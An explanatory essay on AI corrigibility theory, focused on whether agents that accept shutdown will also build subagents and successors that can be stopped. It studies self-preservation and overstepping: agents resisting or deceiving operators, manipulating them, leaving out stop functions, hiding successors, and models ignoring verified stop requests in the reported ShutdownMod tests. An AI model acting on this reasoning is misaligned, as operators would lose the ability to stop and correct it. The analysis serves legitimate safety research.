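# Shutdown and the agents an AI creates: the subagent and successor problem

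## The shutdown problem and the 2015 requirement on new agents

The subagent and successor problem in AI safety theory is how to design an AI agent that stops when its operators tell it to and builds only agents that will also stop when told. A construction project shows why the second requirement matters. An agent in charge of the site writes the software that drives the cranes and diggers, but leaves out a stop function because it would take time to write and test. When the operators later press the agent's shutdown button, the agent halts as its designers intended, but the machines keep working.

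Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, describe a project of this kind. Three of the four authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, and the fourth, Stuart Armstrong, worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. MIRI released the text in October 2014, and its announcement, *New paper*, presented corrigibility as a new problem area. The paper was written with machines far more capable than any of that time in mind, but the same basic pattern has since become an ordinary operational hazard. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, describe an operator who terminates a supervising agent while the sub-agents it launched keep running. Their remedy is to pass the stop signal down the chain, which works if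 somebody has built the chain to carry it. The 2015 paper is about whether the agent itself would have any reason to build it that way.

### Why an agent would avoid shutdown

The paper models an agent as an expected utility maximiser. The agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. For each available action, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the highest total. Saying that the agent "wants" something is shorthand for its utility function scoring that thing highly.

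The argument does not assume that the agent has a survival instinct. *Utility indifference*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of an agent built to make paperclips, which resists being switched off because it expects fewer paperclips if it is off. The same holds for nearly any goal that takes time to achieve. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Writing a shutdown routine into the agent's code does not help if the agent can edit that code, since its goal then gives it a reason to delete the routine.

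Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes the step from "most goals" to "most agents", because an agent may have many goals at once, including respect for what people prefer. Staying switched on may serve one of these goals and damage another, so the agent will not necessarily resist shutdown on balance. This objection is strong against Thorstad's main target, the further claim that agents would resist shutdown even when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. It is weaker against the 2015 paper, which assumes that programmers will probably misstate the goal on the first try. An agent that gives human wishes the right weight would let people switch it off, but the shutdown button is meant for cases where the programmers got that weight wrong.

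Current language models mostly comply with stop requests, but not always. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recorded work sessions and gave seven models a way to check that each request came from the authorised operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of coding tasks, 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers and 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks, where the worst model reached 11.7%. Some carried on after confirming that the request was genuine. In 12% to 26% of the failures, depending on the setting, the model gave an explanation that put the task first. This is roughly what the coffee argument predicts, though a stated reason is weak evidence of what caused the behaviour. The tests cover only the agent that receives the request, not any process it might have started beforehand.

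### What the 2015 paper asks for

A subagent is a new agent or automated process that an agent builds to work on its behalf, like the software in the cranes. A successor is an agent that takes over from the original, including the original itself after it has rewritten its own code. Self-modification and building new machines count as one problem here because in both cases the agent decides what sort of agent will act later.

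Soares and colleagues require at least four things of an agent they call corrigible. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to correct it or shut it down. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least report the breakage. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct or stop the system as the system builds new parts or modifies itself. They restate this last requirement as a rule that a corrigible agent may create new agents only if those are also corrigible.

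That is a great deal to formalise, so the authors turn to a smaller case, the shutdown problem, in which the only correction available is a button that turns the agent off. They look for a utility function that meets five desiderata:

1. It gives the agent a reason to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent the press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to bring the press about in some other way.
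4. It gives the agent a reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as those agents also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent pursues its normal goal as well as it can.

The crane software violates Desideratum 4, which is much narrower than the rule that new agents must be corrigible. A subagent could meet Desideratum 4 by halting promptly at every press of the shutdown button, while lying to the programmers about what it did in between. The corrigibility rule also covers later generations, because a corrigible agent must itself create only corrigible agents. Desideratum 4, read literally, requires only that the agents built by the original agent obey the shutdown command. If a subagent stops but the machines it built keep running, whether it has "obeyed" depends on what counts as shutting down, which the wording does not specify.

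Later authors often narrowed the problem further. Thornley defines it in three parts: the agent shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, it neither prevents nor causes the press, and it otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley acknowledges in a footnote that the 2015 notion of corrigibility is broader and also covers new subagents and self-modification. Thorstad likewise leaves out of scope how to preserve shutdown across new systems. Narrowing the problem is a reasonable way to make it tractable, but a design can solve the three-part problem and still leave an agent's subagents running after the agent shuts down.

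### Why not simply penalise unstoppable machines?

Soares and colleagues reject an approach that an engineer might try first, which is to leave the agent's goal alone and deduct points for deceiving the programmers, blocking access to the button, or constructing a new agent that has no button. A penalty does not remove the agent's reason for the behaviour, and it gives the agent a reason to look for another way to achieve the same end that the penalty does not cover.

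An agent that loses points for building "agents without shutdown buttons" might write a long script that its programmers' definition does not count as an agent, or fit every machine with a button that nobody can reach. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the general pattern, describes a similar problem in an AI whose goal is human happiness. If the AI is forbidden to administer heroin, it will very likely find another drug, or another trick, with much the same effect. According to the article, theAI's setting affects how hard this problem is to avoid. In noughts and crosses, a programmer can forbid the centre square and be sure that no other square is secretly equivalent, because there are only nine, but nobody can list every physical arrangement that amounts to an unstoppable machine.

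Even if the agent never finds a loophole, the paper argues, the programmers have built a system that spends its effort looking for ways to harm them, and they should have built one that does not run the search. The paper compares the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a cooling element to fight the heating coil, which a sensible designer would not do. One can accept this as an ideal and still think that a well-drafted penalty is better than none. The objection does make clear that the paper is looking for a utility function under which the agent never stands to gain from an unstoppable subagent.

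### A model in three steps

*Corrigibility* uses a simplified three-step model to look for such a function. The agent takes a first action, a1. The programmers then either press the button or don't, and the agent makes an observation, o, that shows whether they pressed it. Finally, the agent takes a second action, a2. The first action can change the probability of a press, since it may include deceiving the programmers or disabling the button. The agent chooses a2 to maximise its utility U(a1, o, a2) given a1 and o, and it chooses a1 to maximise expected utility, knowing how it will choose a2.

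The task is to combine two utility functions into one function, U, that meets the five desiderata. Normal utility, U_N, scores outcomes by the goal the programmers wrote down. It is considered untrusted because it may contain mistakes. Shutdown utility, U_S, scores outcomes by how well the agent has shut down.

In the simplest version, U_S depends only on the last action, giving a high score if that action counts as shutting down and a low score if not. This is good enough for an agent that cannot build anything, but it fails for one that can. Suppose that the first action, a1, is either "write crane software with a stop function" or "write crane software without one", and that the last action, a2, is "power down my own hardware" in both cases. A U_S that depends only on a2 gives both histories a high score, although in the second the cranes keep running. U_S therefore has to depend on a1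 as well, and the 2015 paper makes that change when it considers agents that can create subagents that do not obey shutdown commands. *Shutdown problem* (Yudkowsky, 2016) includes the same condition in its description of a shutdown utility, which requires the agent to suspend itself without first hiding a copy elsewhere to carry on with the old goal.

Writing a U_S that rates unstoppable subagents badly is a separate difficulty. The designer has to decide whether cranes should freeze the moment the button is pressed, perhaps with a load over somebody's head, and whether the agent should take down what it has half built, which might keep parts of it running for days. The complaint about penalties applies here too, since such a U_S needs a definition of an unstoppable machine. The paper assumes that a suitable U_S is available, while acknowledging that this is unrealistic. This lets it isolate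 the question of whether U_S can be combined with U_N so that the low rating has any effect on what the agent does.

### Joining the two goals

The obvious way to combine U_N and U_S is to score outcomes by U_N if nobody presses the button and by U_S if somebody does. This handles successors fairly well. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that an agent with this joint goal would want its successors to share it, because a successor that ignored the button would score badly on the joint goal after a press. The problem is that the agent now cares which of the two scores it gets.

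For example, suppose that the agent expects 10 points from its normal work, that a clean shutdown is worth 2, and that the chance of a press is one half. Its expected score is 6. Suppose also that deceiving the programmers would take 1 point from its normal work but cut the chance of a press to one in ten. Deception would then raise its expected score to 8.3 (0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2). If a clean shutdown were worth 20 instead, the agent would gain by provoking a press, which the 2015 paper notes it could do by behaving alarmingly. The paper proves both results in general. If an action lowers the chance of a press but reduces U_N, the agent will take it when the value of shutdown is low enough. If an action raises the chance of a press but reduces U_N, the agent will take it when that value is high enough.

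Setting the value of shutdown at exactly 10 removes both temptations only while normal work is also worth 10, so the value has to change with the agent's prospects. An agent that wins the lottery has more to lose from a press than before. If a setback leaves the agent expecting only 4 points from carrying on, it would rather shut down and get 10.

### The indifference correction

Armstrong had already proposed a way of doing this in *Utility indifference* (2010). In his example, a person holds a detonator that can destroy an AI of uncertain loyalty. An AI that counts its own destruction as a loss will try to interfere with the detonator. Armstrong proposed rescaling the AI's utility so that worlds in which the explosion happens are worth, on average, as much as worlds in which it does not, which leaves the AI with nothing to gain by interfering. The note ends with a caution that this indifference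 might not survive in an AI that redesigns itself.

Soares and colleagues adapt the technique to their three-step model. If nobody presses the button, the agent receives U_N. If somebody does, it receives U_S plus a correction that depends on the first action:

f(a1) = E[U_N | not pressed; a1] − E[U_S | pressed; a1]

Here E[U_N | not pressed; a1] is the normal utility the agent expects from a1 given that the button is not pressed, and E[U_S | pressed; a1] is the shutdown utility it expects from a1 given that the button is pressed. The first term of the correction is a bonus that gives the agent, after a press, the normal utility it would have expected without one, which removes its reason to prevent a press. The second term is a penalty equal to the utility the agent expects from shutting down, which removes its reason to cause a press.

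With the numbers from before, the plan that leaves the programmers alone has a correction of 10 − 2 = 8, so a press yields 2 + 8 = 10 points, the same as no press. The plan that deceives them is worth 9 points without a press, and its correction of 7 makes a press worth 9 as well. Deception therefore lowers the total from 10 to 9 however it changes the chance of a press, so the agent leaves the programmers alone. After the setback, carrying on and shutting down are both worth 4. (In a longer model, the correction needs a separate value for each partial history of actions and observations.) The agent also still shuts down when the button is pressed. The last action a2 cannot change f(a1), so the agent chooses a2 by U_S alone, and Desideratum 1 holds.

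The paper's Theorem 4 generalises the arithmetic. Without a press, the expected value of a first action is E[U_N | not pressed; a1]. With a press it is E[U_S | pressed; a1] + f(a1), in which the two shutdown terms cancel and leave E[U_N | not pressed; a1] once more. Both branches have the same value, so the probability of a press makes no difference, and for every first action

E[U; a1] = E[U_N | not pressed; a1].

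The agent therefore ranks its first actions only by the normal utility it expects from them if the button is not pressed. Until a press, it behaves like an agent that pursues U_N and is certain that nobody will ever press the button, which keeps it from interfering with the programmers. But it also writes the crane software in its first action. U_S is the only part of the design that penalizes a crane without a stop function, and it has cancelled out of that choice, so utility indifference fails Desideratum 4.

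## Why utility indifference fails, and the repairs of 2017 to 2023

Soares and colleagues state the failure as Theorem 6, which follows from Theorem 4 in one step. Suppose first action A has an expected normal utility ε higher than first action B's if the button is not pressed, while B has an expected shutdown utility δ higher than A's if it is pressed. The agent ranks first actions only by the normal utility it expects without a press, so it chooses A, however small ε is and however large δ is.

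The construction project shows what this means in practice. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

| Crane software | U_N without a press | U_S after a press | Correction f | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stop function | 100 | −1000 | 100 − (−1000) = 1100 | −1000 + 1100 = 100 |
| Stop function | 99 | 0 | 99 − 0 = 99 | 0 + 99 = 99 |

The agent gets 100 points if it leaves out the stop function and 99 if it writes it, whether or not anyone presses the button. It therefore leaves the function out, however likely a press is.

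The correction removes the agent's incentive to write the stop function. If the cranes keep running after a press, the agent loses 1,000 points of shutdown utility, but the correction rises by the same 1,000 points to keep the two branches equal. Without any correction, an agent that switched from U_N to U_S at a press would write the stop function whenever the chance of a press was above about one in a thousand, though it would also have a motive to prevent the press.

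Theorem 6 does not imply that the agent seeks out unstoppable machines. If both versions of the software yielded 99 points of normal utility, the agent would be indifferent and might write either. If a stop function helped the cranes do their job, say by preventing collisions, the agent would include it. But it won't spend any resources just to make the cranes stoppable, and Soares and colleagues count time and computing power as resources. Since a stop function nearly always takes some effort to write and test, exact ties should be rare. The same reasoning applies when the agent acquires hardware, starts new processes or rewrites its own code.

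### The conflict with Desideratum 5

The problem comes partly from the desiderata themselves, so a cleverer correction would not solve it on its own. Utility indifference satisfies Desideratum 5, the pursuit of the normal goal, very strictly, because until a press the agent acts exactly like a maximiser of U_N that expects no press. Such a maximiser chooses 100 over 99, so it leaves out the stop function. Any other design that copies its behaviour before a press will do the same, but Desideratum 4 requires the agent to keep the stop function and accept the 99.

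So the agent has to give up some normal utility. Soares and colleagues ask how much but don't answer. They rule out "at all costs", because an agent with that instruction could use valuable resources to check and recheck that it was able to shut down. On the building site, it might keep testing the cranes' stop function instead of building.

They also remark that Armstrong's own version of utility indifference, then forthcoming, avoids the failure in Theorem 6. But it makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, which leads it to take bad gambles, among other things.

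Their version has a similar fault. Suppose that normal utility is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so that watching the coin is worth 5. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the normal utility expected *given no press* is 10, and the agent builds the arm even though the arm doesn't affect the coin. Soares and colleagues thought this fault might be fixable if the agent reasoned about what would happen if nobody pressed the button, rather than about what the absence of a press reveals. They expected the subagent failure to be harder to fix.

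### Carey's example

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, found that a different version of indifference also fails to preserve shutdown in subagents. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a framework for systems that learn what a person values from that person's behaviour. In Carey's game, such a system has a sign error in its reward function one time in ten. In half of those cases, the error can lead it to a plan that loses the person 50 points. The best possible outcome is worth only 2 points, so if the person can't stop the faulty system, the expected score is negative whatever instructions they give.

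Carey hard-codes the system to shut down when told to, but this works only in certain "button states", which the system may be able to avoid. To remove its motive for avoiding them, Carey gives the system a reward for shutting down equal to what it would have expected to receive if it had continued from the button state. Carey calls this a "very naive interpretation" of utility indifference.

If the detour around the button state then leaves the system slightly worse off, the system passes through the button state and the person can stop it. If the detour leaves the system slightly better off, perhaps because it can put the button's hardware to some other use, the system takes the detour and the person can lose the 50 points. The detour can also represent removing the parts that carry out the shutdown, so Carey counts this as a failure to preserve shutdown in subagents. Carey's compensation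 is cruder than the 2015 formula, but in both designs the shutdown mechanism is safe only as long as the system loses nothing by keeping it.

Carey also considers making the system exactly indifferent at all times. Such a system often has no preferred action. The human could break the ties, but a tie would arise whenever the system had the option of shutting down. It would therefore defer to the human in every button state, leaving little reason to give it any autonomy.

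### Causal indifference

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, analyse a design that does make the agent pay for stoppable subagents. They call it causal indifference and trace it to Taylor (2016), in *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference*. Let H be the human's request, with H = 0 for "shut down" and H = 1 for "carry on", and let R_N and R_S be the normal and shutdown utilities. The agent chooses the plan that maximises

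E[R_N | do(H = 1)] + E[R_S | do(H = 0)].

The notation do(H = 1) means that something outside the model sets the request to "carry on", regardless of what the agent did beforehand. For every plan, the agent calculates how well the plan would do if each request were set this way, then adds the two scores. Its plan cannot change the requests in this calculation, so the agent gains nothing by influencing the real one, but it gains by being ready for both.

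This is the kind of counterfactual reasoning that Soares and colleagues had suggested for the coin problem, and it works there. If an outside force keeps the button unpressed, the coin still lands tails half the time, so the arm leaves the expected normal utility at 5. It also changes the result for the cranes:

- Without a stop function: 100 + (−1000) = −900.
- With a stop function: 99 + 0 = 99.

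The agent writes the stop function because the shutdown penalty is larger than the normal utility it would save by leaving the function out. The real chance of a press plays no part in the decision. If the designer had set the penalty for running cranes at half a point, leaving out the stop function would score 99.5, and the agent would leave it out. A penalty of 1,000 would also fail if writing the stop function reduced normal utility by 1,500 points. The penalty is therefore the most normal utility the agent will give up to keep a subagent stoppable, which amounts to an answer to the question that the 2015 paper left open.

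Carey and Everitt's Proposition 17 sets out when a large enough penalty is sufficient. They take R_S to be −k if the system or any of its subagents is still running, and 0 if all of them have shut down. The proposition then rests on two assumptions:

1. Once k is large enough, any plan that is optimal under the formula ensures that the human is *vigilant* and is itself *cautious*. A vigilant human requests shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse, in expectation, than stopping it. A cautious agent is one that people can always shut down without expected harm to the human, so it has not made itself indispensable.
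2. At least one available plan is *obedient*, meaning that a request to shut down is certain to result in shutdown, subagents included.

Under these assumptions, there is some k for which the agent is obedient and cautious and ensures vigilance. Utility indifference requires a much stronger condition for a similar but somewhat weaker guarantee, namely that every first action that is best for the normal goal leaves the agent able to obey. The crane example violates this condition. Causal indifference requires only that an obedient plan exists, because the penalty then steers the agent towards it.

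The proof requires k to exceed twice the best attainable normal utility, divided by the probability that a disobedient plan leaves something running. If the best attainable normal utility is 100 points and that probability is one in a thousand, k must exceed 200,000. Lower probabilities require larger penalties, and very large penalties bring back the trouble with "at all costs". If k is 1,000,000, for example, the agent gains by sacrificing up to 10 points of normal utility on an inspection that lowers the chance of a failed shutdown by one in 100,000.

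The assumption about vigilance is the more demanding of the two, since it requires that the agent not corrupt the human's judgement. In an example from Carey and Everitt, the agent earns extra reward by manipulating an operator, who may then fail to request a shutdown that they would have wanted. An agent designed with causal indifference chooses to manipulate, and the operator does worse on average than if the agent had shut down. Taylor describes a stranger case, in which the agent plans for a world where the button fails to go down when people try to press it. People in that world might resort to bombs, so the agent prefers a policy that stops them, for example through psychological manipulation.

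The result for subagents also depends on what counts as shutdown. Carey and Everitt define shutdown to include any subagents, so the penalty applies to them automatically. But they acknowledge that how to define shutdown for advanced systems has had little attention.

### Holtman's design

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, had already claimed to satisfy all five desiderata. The test case is a simulated car factory. Each petrol car earns the agent 2 points before the shutdown button is pressed and loses it 2 points afterwards, while an electric car always earns 1. The agent can also divert some production into lobbying for an earlier or later press. When the button is pressed, the agent receives a correction equal to the value of continuing from that state with its normal goal minus the value of continuing with its shutdown goal. With this correction, the agent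 stops lobbying.

Holtman also puts the agent's reward function inside the simulated world, where the agent's actions can change it. The 2015 model keeps the utility function outside the world, and Holtman blames part of the negative result on that choice.

The difference matters for successors. Suppose, again for illustration, that normal work is worth 100 points and a proper shutdown is worth 20. After a press, an agent with its shutdown goal intact gets 20 + 100 − 20 = 100. If the agent had earlier rewritten that goal, so that its successor shut down badly and earned only 5 by the original standard, the total would be 5 + 100 − 20 = 85. The correction still subtracts the 20 points an *intact* agent would have earned, so rewriting the goal loses 15 points. If there is some chance of a press, the agent therefore has a reason to leave its shutdown goal alone.

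An unstoppable subagent is different because it belongs to the surrounding world, which is the same in both calculations. It lowers the score after a press and the amount subtracted equally, so the correction again fully compensates the agent. In Holtman's simulation, the agent can add a second petrol-car line run by a subagent, with or without a stop function, at the same cost. As expected, with the correction alone, it is indifferent between the two.

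Holtman adds a term, g_c, that deducts 10,000 points from the normal reward in any state from which an agent with the shutdown goal could not reach a set minimum score. The penalty works because the correction cancels shutdown utility out of the agent's early choices but leaves normal utility in, so a penalty within normal utility still affects those choices. On the building site, omitting the stop function would now be worth 100 − 10,000 = −9,900 with or without a press, against 99 for including it. In the simulation, the agent with g_c builds the stoppable line. Holtman accepts that this agent no longer behaves exactly like a maximiser of the original normal goal, and treats this as a permitted exception to Desideratum 5.

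Holtman also tried multiplying the correction by 0.9. That agent also builds the stoppable line, because what happens after a press now slightly affects its earlier choices. But it starts lobbying again.

The formal proofs assume three conditions:

- **C1:** The agent always chooses actions that leave its reward function unchanged, and so would an agent with only the normal goal or only the shutdown goal.
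- **C2:** The rewards do not depend on which of these three reward functions the agent holds.
- **C3:** The physics of the world does not depend on which of them it holds either.

If C3 fails, the agent has a reason to build a device that detects the shutdown goal in its own core and then sabotages electric car production, because this reduces the amount the correction subtracts. A refined correction in Holtman's appendix doesn't need C2 or C3. It still needs a version of C1, which assumes much of what Desideratum 4 requires of successors. Holtman shows that this condition can fail. In one simulation, a visitor offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes its correction. The agent refuses four cars and accepts six. After Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 points for changing the reward function, the agent refuses until the offer reaches about 5,000 cars.

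The proofs under these conditions cover Desiderata 1 and 5. For subagents, Holtman relies on an informal argument and on the simulation, which covers only subagents whose work the shutdown goal measures. Holtman gives the example of a subagent that builds petrol engines instead of whole cars. Because the shutdown goal counts only finished cars, an unstoppable engine line does not lower the agent's score on that goal, and g_c does not reflect it.

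To cover such cases, Holtman assumes that advanced agents will generally want control over their subagents. An agent that is unsure what it will need later does better with subagents that it can stop and redirect. This is plausible, but it only gives the agent a reason to make sure that it can stop a subagent for its own purposes. In Holtman's model the main agent sends the stop signal, and a shutdown goal that ignores engines gives it no reason to send one after the button is pressed. Holtman suggests making components with stop functions the cheapest on the market, or penalizing unstoppable subagents, but concedes that such penalties would need definitions with as few loopholes as possible.

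### Do Holtman's agents protect their own shutdown?

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025), which proposes agents with incomplete preferences instead, dismisses both Armstrong's and Holtman's designs in a footnote. According to Thornley, these agents behave as if they were certain that they will not be shut down, so they have no incentive to preserve their ability to respond to shutdown commands. The footnote cites the section of the 2015 paper that contains Theorem 6, but that section ends by exempting Armstrong's version from the failure, so it only weakly supports the claim about Armstrong.

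For Holtman's agents, the claim is true of the correction alone but not of the full design. In another simulation, something is going to destroy the agent's ability to make electric cars, which it will need after the button is pressed. The agent can prevent this by making one fewer car, but it does so only when g_c is added to the correction. Thornley's footnote does not mention g_c or Holtman's proof that the agent has a reason to protect its shutdown goal.

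Thornley also objects that such agents will make long-term investments even when they are very likely to be shut down before the investments pay off. One of Holtman's runs supports this, since the agent upgrades its assembly line just before the button is pressed and never uses the upgrade. Thornley's conclusion about subagents like the engine line also holds, because neither the shutdown goal nor g_c gives Holtman's agent any reason to make them stoppable.

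## Thornley's agents and what they might build, 2024 to 2025

The designs of Armstrong, Carey and Everitt, and Holtman all start from a utility function that ranks every outcome, then adjust it so that the agent has less reason to interfere with the shutdown button. In February 2024, Thornley instead proposed giving the agent no ranking between early and late shutdown.

An agent has complete preferences if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is indifferent, meaning that the smallest improvement to either option would make it prefer that one. Suppose that a money-making agent with complete preferences prefers a long run in which it earns $2 to an equally long run in which it earns $1, and compare both with some shorter run. If the agent is indifferent between the short run and the $1 run, it must prefer the $2 run to the short one, which gives it a reason to delay shutdown. If it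 is indifferent between the short run and the $2 run, it must prefer the short run to the $1 run, which gives it a reason to hurry shutdown. Thornley proves that the same problem arises for any agent with complete preferences.

People don't always choose like this. Someone might pick at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and again between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chips over plain mint. No set of scores can represent these choices, because pistachio would need the same score as both mint flavors, while mint with chips would need a higher score than plain mint. Thornley uses the example to argue that incomplete preferences are possible and even ordinary.

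POST (Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories) applies the idea to shutdown. A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, and its length is how long the agent runs before shutdown. A POST-agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. "Preference" here is defined by behaviour alone. The agent prefers X to Y if it reliably chooses X, and lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses each. To train this in, developers give the agent less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length and keep it from remembering its earlier choices, so that it does best by choosing lengths at random. Thornley and colleagues found that the method worked well on simple reinforcement learning agents.

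### Allow and Resist

An agent that chose at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it would be useless. Thornley answers that a competent agent never faces a simple choice between the two, because whatever it does, it gives every shutdown time some probability. Its options differ in how likely each time is and in how well things go if shutdown comes then. Thornley gives the example of an agent that cares only about paperclips, knows that people want to shut it down, and has to give up one paperclip to resist.

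| | Total if shutdown comes at step 2 | Total if shutdown comes at step 3 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An ordinary expected utility maximiser resists because resisting has the higher expected total, 1.8 against 1.2. But Resist yields one fewer paperclip in both middle columns. Its higher total comes entirely from making the later shutdown more likely, and a POST-agent has no preference for later shutdown. Resisting would therefore give up a paperclip for nothing, and Thornley argues that a competent agent won't do that, just as someone who likes all the flavours on a prize wheel equally won't bribe the ice cream seller to bias the spin.

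Under the general condition, Neutrality, the agent reliably chooses one option over another if both give some probability to the same shutdown times and the first is better given at least one of those times and no worse given any other. Thornley called a similar condition Timestep Dominance in 2024. The same reasoning would be a mistake for an agent with ordinary preferences. A car owner who pays a shady character $10 for "protection" is $10 worse off whether or not the windscreen gets smashed, but paying can still make sense because the owner prefers an intact windscreen. A POST-agent has no such preference about when it shuts down.

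Neutrality keeps the agent from resisting shutdown as long as resisting means losing something it values, which Thornley thinks is almost always true. Neutrality doesn't settle many other choices, such as whether to give up money now for more later. A stronger condition, Neutrality+, settles these by having the agent calculate each option's expected utility given each shutdown time, then add up the results regardless of how likely the option makes each time.

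### The agents it builds

The shutdown times in this calculation are those of the original agent. Suppose that the agent on the building site is neutral and that adding a stop function to the cranes would reduce its work by one point. If it cares only about what gets built before its own shutdown, it gains a point by leaving the function out, no matter when that shutdown comes, so neutrality requires it to leave the function out. Theorem 6 gave much the same result for utility indifference. If the agent also cares about what the cranes build afterwards, it has a stronger reason to leave them running.

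POST allows a remedy, because it places almost no limits on preferences between trajectories of the same length. Developers could train the agent to count an unstoppable crane as a heavy loss whenever its own shutdown comes, and the agent would then write the stop function. In 2024, Thornley expected that something like this would be necessary, with "only create corrigible subagents" trained in as a separate goal. But that brings back the difficulties that POST was meant to avoid. The agent might learn a slightly different goal, or pretend during training to have learned the intended one.

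Thornley suggests that both difficulties would be milder for a POST-agent that doesn't care what happens after its own shutdown. A stoppable subagent and an unstoppable one behave much the same until people want to stop them. At that point people will probably want to stop the original agent too, and it won't resist. The two subagents then differ mainly after the original has shut down, when it doesn't care what happens, so it has little to gain from building the unstoppable kind or from faking the goal in training.

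Repairing a broken shutdown button is a parallel case that shows how this might help. Suppose that a real repair means connecting ten wires, but training has left the agent with an urge that connecting nine will satisfy. A money-maximising agent has a strong reason to stop at nine, since a working button could cut its earnings short. A POST-agent lacks that reason, so it has no incentive to fake the repair if connecting all ten wires takes no more effort or resources.

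The argument for subagents needs more than POST, though, because developers would also have to train the agent not to care about anything after its shutdown. This restricts the agent's goals and could make it less useful. An agent that builds a bridge, for example, should care whether the bridge stands after the agent has been switched off. The argument also assumes that people want to stop the parent and the subagent at about the same time. If the operators want to stop one badly behaved crane and keep the rest of the project going, the parent loses work during a period it cares about when the crane's stop function is used. Thornley lists the whole discussion under issues still to address and says that much of it is uncertain.

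### The secret successor

A commenter on the 2024 post described a case in which a neutral agent has a reason to hide what it builds. The agent satisfies Timestep Dominance and cares only about the number of paperclips in the long run. It can build a successor that has no shutdown button and will keep making paperclips whatever happens to the original. It can build this successor openly, or use slightly more resources to build it in secret.

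Secrecy looks like Resist, since the agent pays a cost and makes its own early shutdown less likely. But people who find out about the successor can do two things: shut down the original agent and fight the successor. Holding the original's shutdown time fixed removes only the effect of secrecy on the original's shutdown. The successor still does better if nobody knows that it is coming. Some illustrative paperclip totals make this clearer:

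| | Original shut down before the successor is finished | Original still running when the successor is finished |
|---|---|---|
| Build openly | 10 | 400 |
| Build in secret | 9 | 999 |

Building the successor openly yields one more paperclip in the left-hand column, but in the right-hand column people who know about the successor fight it and limit it to 400. Neither option is better in both columns, so Timestep Dominance doesn't decide between them. Under Neutrality+, with the two columns weighted equally, openness scores 410 and secrecy scores 1,008, so secrecy is favoured.

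Thornley called this a nice point and replied that the 400 may be too low. If the agent builds openly and nobody shuts it down, that suggests people are more willing to cooperate than it had thought, so they might leave the successor alone as well. If the 400 were 1,000, building openly would be better in both columns.

The commenter answered that it was extremely unclear why people would have failed to shut the agent down in such an unlikely case. They might approve of the successor, but they might also have noticed too late or be busy fighting it. The commenter offered the example as a worst case, perhaps with unrealistic details, to show that the guarantee fails at least once and so probably fails elsewhere too.

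In a later exchange about a similar case, Thornley argued that an agent would benefit from secrecy only if openness led people to fight the new machine without shutting down the agent that made it, and that people would probably just shut down the agent. That prediction is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out a reason for secrecy, because a neutral agent ignores how likely its own shutdown is. Suppose that 99 times out of 100, people would shut down an agent that built a successor openly. The agent's choice still depends on what happens when they don't. If people usually leave the successor alone then, the agent loses little by being open. If they usually fight it, the agent has a reason for secrecy, however rarely it avoids shutdown.

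The commenter also considered making the rare case more favourable by having people commit to sparing the agent, and letting it do whatever it wants, in a small random fraction of cases. If the agent survived, this commitment would be the most likely explanation, so it could expect its successor to survive too. The commenter rejected the idea, mainly because anyone who could make an AI care so much about an unlikely promise, and get humanity to keep it, could make the AI safe by simpler means.

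In a 2025 paper, Thornley discusses a related problem and credits Christian Tarsney and Ryan Greenblatt with suggesting situations of this kind. In his version, if the agent resists and survives, it expects to make 10 paperclips at the second step instead of 2, because surviving would show that it is powerful. Neutrality then no longer rules out resistance. Thornley replies that surviving with hardly any effort would be stronger evidence of power, so the agent might then expect to make 11 paperclips. The agent would therefore put almost no effort into resisting, which would raise its chance of surviving only from 0.1 to 0.1001.

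This is a good answer when survival is only evidence. It doesn't carry over to the secret successor, because secrecy actually protects the successor. Spending more on secrecy can produce more paperclips, so the agent has no general reason to keep the effort small.

### Copies, altered copies and other programs

In the 2025 paper, Thornley sets aside the broader problem of corrigibility, citing Rubi Hudson, who treats subagents as a separate problem. But Thornley argues that neutral agents are less likely than one might fear to create agents that resist shutdown. The easiest way for an AI to make a capable new agent is to copy itself, and an exact copy of a neutral agent is also neutral. Making a copy without the neutrality would be harder, because the agent would have to change the right parameters without damaging the copy's abilities. That would probably take training, and the agent would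 then face its own alignment problem, a point for which Thornley cites Peter Salib. It would have no more assurance than human developers have that the new agent would do what its creator wanted.

The claim about exact copies is correct, but it shows only that each copy is neutral about *its own* shutdown. Elsewhere in the paper, Thornley explains why a neutral robot still looks both ways before crossing a road. The robot can cross at once, with an even chance of scoring 4 or 0, or wait and score 3 for certain. Shutdown comes at the same time either way, so the robot compares an expected score of 2 with a certain 3 and waits. Thornley defines shutdown as the receipt of a particular signal, so being hit by a car counts as an ordinary loss, which the robot can give something up to avoid.

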